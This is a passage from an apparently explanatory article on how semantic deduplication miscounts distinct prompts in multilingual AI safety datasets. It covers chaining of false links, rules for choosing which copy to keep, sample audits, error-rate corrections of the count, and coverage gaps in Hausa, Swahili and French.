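In the bottom row, the detector correctly classifies 99.98 percent of unrelated pairs, yet four fifths of the dataset ends up in one group. A builder who keeps one prompt per group would report 1,620 unique prompts instead of 10,000.

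SemDeDup's rule deletes a text only if that text is directly linked to a higher-ranked one, so the rule can keep several texts from one chain. The last column assumes that the ranking is unrelated to the links and that the software compares every pair. Under those assumptions, chaining affects the rule less, but the rule still deletes more than half the prompts in the bottom row.

The average number of false links per prompt is the error rate multiplied by the number of other prompts. With one false link per 100,000 pairs, f is about 0.5 percent for 1,000 prompts, 5 percent for 10,000 and 50 percent for 100,000. A threshold that works well on a pilot sample can therefore fail on the full dataset.

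This also means that the detector's error rate per pair must be more than 50 times as high in the Swahili example as in the English one. With random links and chaining, an f of 20 percent among 900 distinct Swahili items requires about one false link per 2,250 pairs, while an f of 2 percent among 5,000 English items requires one per 125,000.

A modest difference between scores could cause that gap. If the scores of unrelated pairs follow a bell curve with the same spread in both languages, the Swahili average only has to be about one standard deviation higher. With a standard deviation of 0.10, that means, for example, an average of 0.50 instead of 0.40. The floors that Sun and colleagues measured with LaBSE differed between language pairs by as much as 0.22.

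### Why real false links are not random

Real detectors' errors aren't spread evenly, because some texts match many others. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in software that finds records of the same restaurant, person or song. A record with the name Sakura Sushi but no address or phone number matches both a Sakura Sushi in Portland and another in Seattle, because nothing in it conflicts with either. Chaining then merges the two restaurants, although the software never compared them directly.

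A short, general prompt could do the same. "Can you help me with my landlord?" may score high against separate questions about a deposit, repairs and eviction. If all three scores exceed the threshold, the software treats four prompts as one.

Pavani and colleagues compared three ways of forming groups. The simplest puts each record in the group of its best match and follows no further links. Chaining merges all records connected by links. The third method starts with the groups from the simplest method and merges two of them only if a comparison of up to three typical records from each finds no clear mismatch. The table gives F1 scores for four of their six datasets, based on which pairs of records were grouped together.

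| Dataset | Best match only | Chaining | Checked merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (academic references) | 0.321 | 0.885 | 0.876 |
| Geo Settlements (places) | 0.889 | 0.771 | 0.972 |
| MB 200K (music) | 0.540 | 0.000 | 0.277 |
| NCV (5 million records) | 0.667 | 0.002 | 0.667 |

On MB 200K and NCV, common values joined unrelated records into huge groups. On Cora, chaining found many duplicates that had no direct link to each other. Chaining raises both r and f in the formula, so avoiding it entirely would leave more repeats in some datasets.

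Pavani and colleagues conclude that chaining is safe if precision is above 0.9 beforehand, but their own results don't fully support this. On Geo Settlements, chaining lowered precision from 0.994 with best matches only to 0.720. Checking merges is safer than relying on a precision figure, although it could not fix the results on MB 200K. These datasets contain short structured records, so the exact scores are weak evidence about prompts.

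Embeddings can also create bridges. Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, studied hubs, which are texts that appear among the nearest neighbours of many others. In 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, 268 texts were empty or contained only spaces. Ten of these were each among the ten nearest neighbours of more than 100 other texts, and 252 were not near neighbours of any.

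The problem was much smaller in two other collections, news articles and Yahoo questions. A hub doesn't always cause false links, because a nearest neighbour can still score below the duplicate threshold. But deleting empty texts before running the detector is easy and removes one possible source of false links.

False links also concentrate in topics with a shared vocabulary and in prompts that share a template. Suppose all 500 false links in the earlier example fall among 100 cybersecurity prompts. Those prompts then average ten links each, so all 100 almost certainly form one group. The count falls by only 99, to 9,901, whereas 500 random links lowered it to about 9,500. The total looks more accurate even though the dataset has lost nearly all its cybersecurity prompts.

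### Combining several kinds of links

Builders sometimes link texts on more than one basis, such as similar wording and a shared source document. Each kind of link may produce only small groups on its own, but combining them may merge those groups into much larger ones. Zheng and Xu (2026), in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, tested this on six collections of instructions. They linked passages first by identical or nearly identical content, then by source document, and finally by both.

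The table shows the share of all passages that fell into the largest group.

| Collection | Similar content | Same document | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc2Dial (government services) | 1.31% | 1.56% | 98.80% |
| MyFixit (repair guides) | 0.17% | 0.06% | 41.64% |
| Human Know-How (how-to articles) | 0.79% | 0.26% | 13.76% |
| OpenPI (how-to articles) | 1.93% | 0.15% | 10.57% |
| X-WLP (laboratory protocols) | 0.54% | 0.92% | 10.45% |
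| WIQA (descriptions of processes) | 0.20% | 0.39% | 1.49% |

A standard sentence that appears on two government pages is enough to join everything on both pages into one group, and a few such sentences can join most of the collection. In Doc2Dial, 31,602 passages ended up in 18 groups.

The six collections can't show how often this happens, because Zheng and Xu already knew that MyFixit would collapse when they included it. They also could not establish that links between documents were the specific cause, because the average number of links per passage distinguished the two collapsed collections from the other four just as well. That average is easy to compute, which makes it a convenient warning sign for builders.

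This matters most when builders group items to keep related ones on the same side of a training and test split. A group with 98.80 percent of the data can't be split. Sharing a document doesn't make two prompts duplicates, so a count of unique items should leave out those links.

Some grouping methods limit chains. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026) lists one in which a record can join a group only if it has a direct link to the record at the group's centre. Another removes the weakest links until the two least similar records in every group are similar enough. Both usually produce more groups than chaining. The same links can therefore lead to different counts, so builders need to report the grouping method with the threshold.

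### Which copy the software keeps

Even a correct count of unique queries doesn't determine which languages remain in the dataset. Suppose a detector finds every translation in XSafety and keeps one version of each of the 2,800 unique queries. If it keeps the originals, 2,600 queries remain in Chinese and 200 in English. If it picks versions at random, about 280 remain in each of the ten languages.

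Published rules for choosing the copy vary widely:

- *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, keeps the longest document in each group.
- *UltraData-Code* (2026), a collection of program code, ranks the files in a group by the popularity and age of their repositories, then by length. It keeps the top half of each group.
- Lee and colleagues kept the copy in the test or validation set when a text also occurred in the training set.

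None of these projects designed its rule for prompts in several languages. Keeping the longest text makes sense for editions of a book, since shorter versions may be incomplete. In a group of translations, the same rule would favour languages that need more characters. A Chinese prompt is usually much shorter than its German translation, so the rule would rarely keep the Chinese version. Measuring length in tokens would instead favour languages whose text the model splits into many small pieces.

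The rule in *UltraData-Code* also affects the count. It reduces a group of 100 copies to 50 files, so the number of remaining files isn't an estimate of the number of distinct ones. There may be good reason to keep several versions for training, but in large groups r in the formula is about one half. In a group of two, the rule removes the one redundant file, so r is 1.

*FineWeb2* keeps one document per group of duplicates, records how many the group contained, and uses the group sizes to set how often each document is repeated in training. For a prompt dataset, also recording the language varieties in each group would help readers see which ones the software removed.

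### Evidence from images that deletion affects groups unevenly

The closest direct test of how semantic deduplication affects different groups used captioned images. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained three models to match images with text. The first used the 375 million pairs still available from LAION-400M, a large web collection. The second used the half that SemDeDup kept. The third also used half, but with a rule for choosing which copies to keep that favours poorly represented groups of people.

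The rule works as follows:

1. The builder describes the groups in words. Slyman and colleagues used 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity.
2. An encoder turns each description into an embedding that can be compared with images.
3. Within each k-means group, the software tracks how similar the images it has kept so far are, on average, to each description.
4. From each new set of duplicates, it keeps the image most similar to the description that is worst represented so far.

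Overall performance hardly changed. On a standard image test, the model's top five guesses included the right label 89.9 percent of the time with the full data and 89.7 percent with either half.

Differences between groups of people did change. Slyman and colleagues tested how well the models recognised 52 occupations and other roles in photographs. For each role, they compared how often a model recognised it in pictures of two groups, such as people with lighter and darker skin. The table shows the average gap in percentage points, with the largest gap for any role after the slash.

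| Groups compared | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine appearance | 10.4 / 30.3 | 11.3 / 34.6 | 10.9 / 29.8 |
| Lighter and darker skin | 10.0 / 35.4 | 11.2 / 34.2 | 10.5 / 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger people | 6.3 / 26.8 | 5.9 / 23.0 | 7.5 / 22.5 |
| Middle-aged and older people | 9.8 / 25.2 | 9.6 / 24.8 | 8.7 / 15.3 |

SemDeDup widened both gender gaps and slightly narrowed the age gaps. For skin tone, the average gap grew while the largest one shrank. FairDeDup had smaller gaps than SemDeDup in every case except the average for middle-aged and younger people.

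Image searches also gave mixed results. The most under-represented gender, racial and age groups appeared even less often with SemDeDup than with the full data. The most over-represented racial and age groups became less over-represented, while the most over-represented gender became more so.

These results show that overall accuracy can stay the same while results for particular groups change. They are weaker evidence that semantic matching caused the changes. Slyman and colleagues did not train a model on a random half of the data, so some of the effect may come from having fewer images. They also describe only one trained model for each dataset, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

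Slyman and colleagues also measured the effect of deduplication on the data itself. They used a smaller set of photographs, for which people had labelled the age, gender and skin tone of everyone shown, and repeated the test with ten random starting points. SemDeDup reduced the share of people outside the largest gender category from 32.92 to 31.91 percent, while FairDeDup reduced it to 32.29 percent. The pattern was the same for skin tone and age. These changes are consistent but small, at about one percentage point or less. The invented example assumes a larger effect, with the Swahili slice losing about two points.

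Builders of prompt datasets could adapt the idea by using language labels instead of descriptions. From each group of translations, the software would keep the version in the language with the fewest surviving prompts. If the detector matched every translation in XSafety correctly, this would leave 280 queries in each language. The rule would not recover a request that the detector had merged with a different one, because it chooses only among texts that the detector treats as duplicates.

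The k-means step limits the rule further. If k-means puts male and female dancers in separate groups, FairDeDup can't balance them. It also couldn't balance languages in a set of prompts if k-means separated the prompts by language.

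## Auditing a coverage claim and correcting it

The invented Swahili slice had 900 distinct items, but the software counted 760. A builder with real data sees only the software's count. To find out how far off it is, someone has to read samples of both the items the software removed and those it kept.

### Carrying out the audit

The audit has five steps, which the builder repeats for each language slice:

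1. Count the items before deduplication (N) and after it (U), in total and by topic. Save the removed items and record what each one matched.
2. Draw a random sample of the removed items. For each one, look for equivalents among the kept items, and then among the other removed ones.
3. Draw a random sample of the kept items. For each one, search the other kept items for equivalents, using a different method from the one that did the deduplication.
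4. Give every sampled item a value by the rules below, and average the values in each sample.
5. Multiply each average by the number of items the sample stands for, and add the two results.

The values work like this:

- A kept item counts as 1 if no other kept item is equivalent to it. If k kept items are equivalent to one another, each counts as 1/k.
- A removed item counts as 0 if an equivalent is still in the dataset. If the software removed all k equivalents, each counts as 1/k.

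The values of any set of equivalent items add up to 1, so step 5 estimates D, the number of distinct items. The search for equivalents stays within the slice for language coverage, but has to include the other languages for a count of requests. In that case, the results for all slices add up to the number of requests.

In the Swahili slice, the software kept 760 items and removed 240. Suppose samples of 100 from each give averages of 0.95 and 0.75. The estimate is

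760 × 0.95 + 240 × 0.75 = 722 + 180 = 902

The same numbers give the two error rates. False merges deleted 180 of the 902 distinct items, so f is 0.20. The detector caught 60 of the 98 redundant items, so r is 0.61. The standard error of the estimate is about 20 items. In a slice this small, it may be worth reading all 240 removed items, so that the only remaining sampling error comes from the kept items.

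Splitting a sample by topic soon leaves too few items in each topic to be useful. It is better to start with the topics that lost an unusually large share of their items and read everything the software removed from them. This would reveal cases like the 100 cybersecurity prompts that the software put in one group.

The detector must process the whole dataset before anyone draws a sample, or the audit can overstate its precision. *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (2022) describes a test on 10,000 synthetic personal records, using a matching rule with a true precision of 52 percent. When the researchers calculated precision from only the records in a labelled sample, they usually got 100 percent, because the calculation left out false matches between sampled records and records outside the sample.

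### Searching for missed duplicates

Step 3 is the hardest, because nobody can compare a prompt with thousands of others by eye. Software has to select a short list of candidates. If the software uses the same encoder as the detector, it will tend to miss the same duplicates.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) describes this problem in a test of software that checks whether titles recommended by language models exist in a catalogue. In the first round, the software under test supplied the candidate matches, so any true match it missed never appeared on the list. As a result, its measured recall was exactly 1.0 on the catalogue where it made the most errors. Ravikumar discarded those labels and built a new candidate list from two searches, one for rare words and one for similar spelling. Only the rare-word search was independent of the software's matching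 rules.

A builder who deduplicated with embeddings could likewise search for shared rare words. This search will find few translations, which are better caught by translating the prompts into English first or using an unrelated encoder. The builder can plant known duplicates to see how many the second search misses. If it finds only half of the 40 repeats left in the Swahili slice, the estimate of distinct prompts rises from 900 to 920. In a translated dataset such as XSafety, missing half the repeats could add thousands.

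### Correcting a count with known error rates

Sometimes the removed items no longer exist, or a reader has only the counts in a paper. Anyone who knows f and r from another test of the detector can still correct the count. The starting point is the formula for the reported count, U = D(1 − f) + (N − D)(1 − r). Collecting the terms that contain D gives

U = N(1 − r) + D(r − f)

and therefore

D = (U − N(1 − r)) / (r − f)

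For the Swahili slice, with f = 0.20 and r = 0.60, this is

(760 − 1,000 × 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 360 / 0.40 = 900

Rogan and Gladen published the same correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers.

The builder can estimate f and r by planting prompts in the dataset. Swahili speakers write 100 new prompts and 100 rewordings of prompts already in the dataset, and the builder adds both sets and runs the detector. The share of new prompts that the detector deletes estimates f, and the share of rewordings that it merges with their originals estimates r. The planted prompts have to resemble the real ones in length and topic, or the rates won't apply to the rest of the slice.

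If the detector deletes 20 of the 100 new prompts, f is 0.20 with a standard error of √(0.20 × 0.80 / 100) = 0.04. The standard error of r is about 0.05. The table shows how errors of this size change the corrected count.

| f | r | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.60 | 818 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 900 |
| 0.24 | 0.60 | 1,000 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 886 |
| 0.20 | 0.65 | 911 |

One standard error in f moves the result to 818 or 1,000, and the slice has only 1,000 items. Errors in r matter much less here because the slice contains few repeats. With m₁ planted new prompts and m₂ planted rewordings, the standard error of the corrected count is roughly

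√(D² × f(1 − f)/m₁ + (N − D)² × r(1 − r)/m₂) / (r − f)

This gives a standard error of 91 items. The 95 percent interval runs from about 720 to the maximum of 1,000, so it includes the uncorrected count of 760. With 400 new prompts instead of 100, the standard error would be about 47, and the interval would exclude 760. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, such as ten items of each kind, and then devoting more of the labelling to whichever error rate adds more uncertainty.

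The direct estimate from samples of removed and kept items had a standard error of only 20, also with 200 labels. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2021) compares the two approaches for government statistics. If the labels are a random sample of the data being measured, the direct method always has the smaller average squared error. But it can be very inaccurate if someone applies its results to data with a different amount of repetition.

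Suppose a second Swahili dataset also has 1,000 items but only 500 distinct ones, with the same f and r as the first. The software keeps 600 items and removes 400. Reusing the averages from the first dataset gives an estimate of 600 × 0.95 + 400 × 0.75 = 870 distinct items, while the correction formula gives the correct count, (600 − 400) / 0.40 = 500. But f and r can also differ between datasets. For example, chains of false links can make f much larger in a bigger dataset.

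### When the correction fails

The correction divides by r − f, so it becomes unstable when a detector removes distinct items almost as often as redundant ones. Suppose r is 0.30, f is 0.25 and the software reports 745 distinct items out of 1,000. The corrected count is 900, but it would be 643 if f were estimated at 0.23 and 1,500 if f were estimated at 0.27. When r and f are equal, the reported count doesn't depend on the number of distinct items, so no correction is possible.

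Very small samples can also produce impossible results. Ravikumar had only three labelled titles that were missing from a film catalogue. The correction then put the share of missing titles below zero for three of the four language models.

Borrowing error rates from another language is risky. If a builder corrects the Swahili count with the English rates, f = 0.02 and r = 0.90, the result is (760 − 100) / 0.88 = 750, which is further from the truth than the original 760. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar problem in a comparison of two language models on biology questions. For one judge, the equivalent of r − f was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Using one set of error rates for both models could make the better model appear worse.

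The rates must also be per item, not per pair, because even a tiny error rate per pair can delete a fifth of a slice. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a related mismatch in checks on AI agents that handle transactions. The researchers measured how many types of error a judge caught, but the correction needed the share of conversation turns, so they treat their corrected figure as a rough illustration.

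### Who can label the samples

In *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), the researchers generated training data in eight languages for filters that detect harmful prompts and answers in Southeast Asia. They paid 32 native speakers $18 an hour to check 100 samples each. Ten of the speakers were Indonesian, but only two were Thai and two Filipino.

If judging one item against its candidates takes two minutes, the 200 items in a slice take under seven hours and cost 120 dollars at that rate. A second annotator doubles the cost but shows how often people disagree about what counts as a duplicate. For most slices, finding qualified annotators will be harder than paying them. Skipping the human check is risky because generated text can be poor in the same languages where annotators are hard to find. Most of the low-quality samples in *SEA-Guard* were in Burmese, where the generator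 sometimes mixed in Thai and English.

A language model can label far more items, but its errors affect the estimate. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used model judges in several languages or in languages with little data. Most relied on a single judge, and the review found a tendency to trust its verdicts too much.

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges' verdicts on the same content in different languages. GPT-4o had the best agreement, at 0.54, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Newer models may do better. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), one judge had an agreement of 0.55 on a dataset where 56 percent of its verdicts were right, and 0.24 on another where 74 percent were right.

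Even a fairly accurate judge can ruin step 3 of the audit. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a judge that decided whether points from two reviews of a scientific paper were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Suppose a judge with these error rates compares each kept prompt with eight candidates, and its errors are independent. It would then wrongly find a match for

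1 − (91/94)⁸ ≈ 23 percent

of the prompts that have none. If the 40 repeats left in the Swahili slice form 40 pairs, 80 kept items have an equivalent, but the judge would report one for about 230. A person should therefore reread the judge's matches, which in a sample of 100 kept items means about 30. Planted duplicates can show how many true matches it misses.

A general accuracy score is a poor guide to choosing a judge for this job. In Ravikumar's test, a rule that accepted every title had an F1 score of 0.78, not far below the 0.86 of a common spelling rule and the 0.90 of a model judge. For a count, the important measure is the difference between the software's total and the human total. The spelling rule was off by 14 percentage points. The model judge was off by only 4, because its 8 false acceptances partly offset its 16 false rejections. If the software's verdicts also decide which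 items to delete, all 24 errors matter.

### SEA-Guard's two filters

*SEA-Guard* checks for prompts with the same meaning, as duplicate detection does, but keeps them instead of removing them. A language model paraphrases each prompt, and the paraphrase stays in the data if a judge decides it has the same meaning. The aim is to make the filter respond to what a prompt asks for rather than to particular words.

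Every correct "yes" from this judge adds a semantic duplicate. A wrong "yes" adds a different request paired with an answer to the original one, and a wrong "no" discards a usable paraphrase. Tasawong and colleagues don't report the judge's error rate, so nobody can correct for these mistakes. Because of the paraphrasing, the final size of 870,000 samples per language is not a count of distinct requests.

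The data had about a million samples per language before a step that the researchers call deduplication. In this step, they used a simple classifier based only on which words occur in a sample, and repeatedly deleted the samples whose safety label it could predict most confidently. This can remove a unique harmful prompt because its vocabulary is typical of harmful prompts, while leaving two identical prompts whose words don't indicate their label.

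The step made sense for training because a model trained on the smaller dataset performed about as well as one trained on the full million samples. But the 13 percent reduction doesn't measure redundancy. If the classifier deletes 13 percent of the distinct samples and 13 percent of the redundant ones, r equals f, and the correction formula can't recover the number of distinct samples.

### Safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French

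An audit of duplicates can't show what was never in the dataset. Finding those gaps requires comparing the contents of each slice with a list of what it should cover. In August 2026, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru did this in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* for 20 datasets with a total of 25 slices in Hausa, Swahili and French. They checked each paper's methods and tables against the released files. The paper for TukaBench, a test of harmful prompts in African languages, describes 986 Hausa prompts, but the release had only 300. It is therefore safer to take N from the files than from the paper.

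The table shows where they found text that people had originally written in each language.

| Kind of harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | native | native | native |
| Harassment | native | native | native |
| Self-harm | none | adapted translations only | native |
| Sexual content | translations only | adapted translations only | native |
| Extremism | none | native, in part | translations only |
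| Misinformation | synthetic or translated only | native | translations only |

Neither Hausa nor Swahili had any native text on self-harm or sexual content, and Hausa had no translated text on self-harm either. People often refer to these subjects indirectly, so translated prompts may miss how speakers talk about them. The amount of data available in a language doesn't fully explain these gaps. Swahili has native data on misinformation because researchers collected tweets about an election, while French has none.

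Reused text made the Swahili data look more varied than they were. AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset, includes relabelled Swahili tweets from three older collections, two of which are AfriSenti and PolitiKweli. Another dataset merges the same three collections into 101,014 items. AfriHate, AfriSenti, PolitiKweli and the merged dataset list about 131,000 Swahili items in total. If the merged dataset contains everything from its sources, at most about 101,000 of these are different texts. The new labels may still be valuable, but they don't add new tweets. Deduplicating each dataset separately would not reveal the overlap.

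Onuoha and colleagues found the datasets by following citations, so they may have missed some that fill some of the gaps. One person assessed each slice, and the team did not measure how often two assessors would agree. The judgments about the severity of each gap are therefore less certain than the counts and the origins of the text, which readers can check against the original papers.

### What the repairs cost

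Once an audit has found a problem, the builder has several ways to reduce it.

| Repair | Main cost | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|
| Source identifiers | little at creation, a lot afterwards | two people independently writing the same request |
| Separate thresholds | labelled pairs for each language pair | false matches that score above true ones |
| Quotas by slice | repeats in the quota, or new prompts to fill it | a wrong count of distinct items |
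| Keeping all items with weights | more storage and computation | a wrong count of distinct items |

Identifiers are easiest to record when the software that translates or paraphrases a prompt also saves its source. Recovering them later takes investigation. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used language models to read the documentation of 83 datasets for training chatbots and similar models, and traced them back through a network of 430 datasets. In one of the 83, open-instruct-v1, 46.48 percent of the items were redundant exact copies, because the same older dataset had entered it by more than one route. Documentation can show that two datasets share a source, but the researchers still had to compare the items to measure the overlap.

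Separate thresholds become expensive as languages are added. Ten languages need 55 thresholds, 45 for pairs of languages and ten for comparisons within a language. Labelling 100 text pairs for each threshold requires 5,500 labels. At two minutes per label and 18 dollars an hour, the labels cost 3,300 dollars, and many of the annotators have to know two languages. A builder with less money could start with the slices that have the highest error rates.

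Quotas preserve a language's share of the dataset but can hide the problem. Suppose the builder sets a quota of 900 Swahili items and refills the slice with 140 randomly chosen removed items. About 105 of these will be distinct and 35 will be repeats. The slice then has 900 items, which matches the true number of distinct items, but only 825 of them are distinct. Writing new prompts avoids the repeats but takes more work.

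The builder can weight suspected duplicates instead of deleting them. Each item in a group of k gets a weight of 1/k, so every group counts once. If a group consists of two different requests, both stay in the dataset at half weight. The weights still add up to the number of groups, so they don't correct the reported count. But the builder can change them after an audit, and can use one set for counting requests and another for measuring language coverage.

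For a new dataset, identifiers and weights are the best place to start, because they take little effort and keep all the data for later corrections. Separate thresholds make sense when the builder must delete items. A quota is useful for controlling the mix of languages in training, but diversity figures should never be based on it.

### What a dataset paper should report

*Position* (2024), a review of 135 text and image datasets, argues that builders should define what they mean by diversity, measure it and test whether the measure works. For a dataset that has gone through automatic deduplication, a paper needs to include:

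- what the count refers to (such as requests, prompts or preference pairs) and what counts as a duplicate
- the number of items before and after deduplication, by language variety and topic, including topics with no items
- how many items in each slice are native, translated or synthetic, how many source items they come from, and which older datasets supplied them
- the encoder, the thresholds, the grouping method and the rule for choosing which copy to keep
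- the estimates of f and r for each slice, with the number of labels, who made them and how the search for missed duplicates worked
- the corrected count with its confidence interval, next to the uncorrected one
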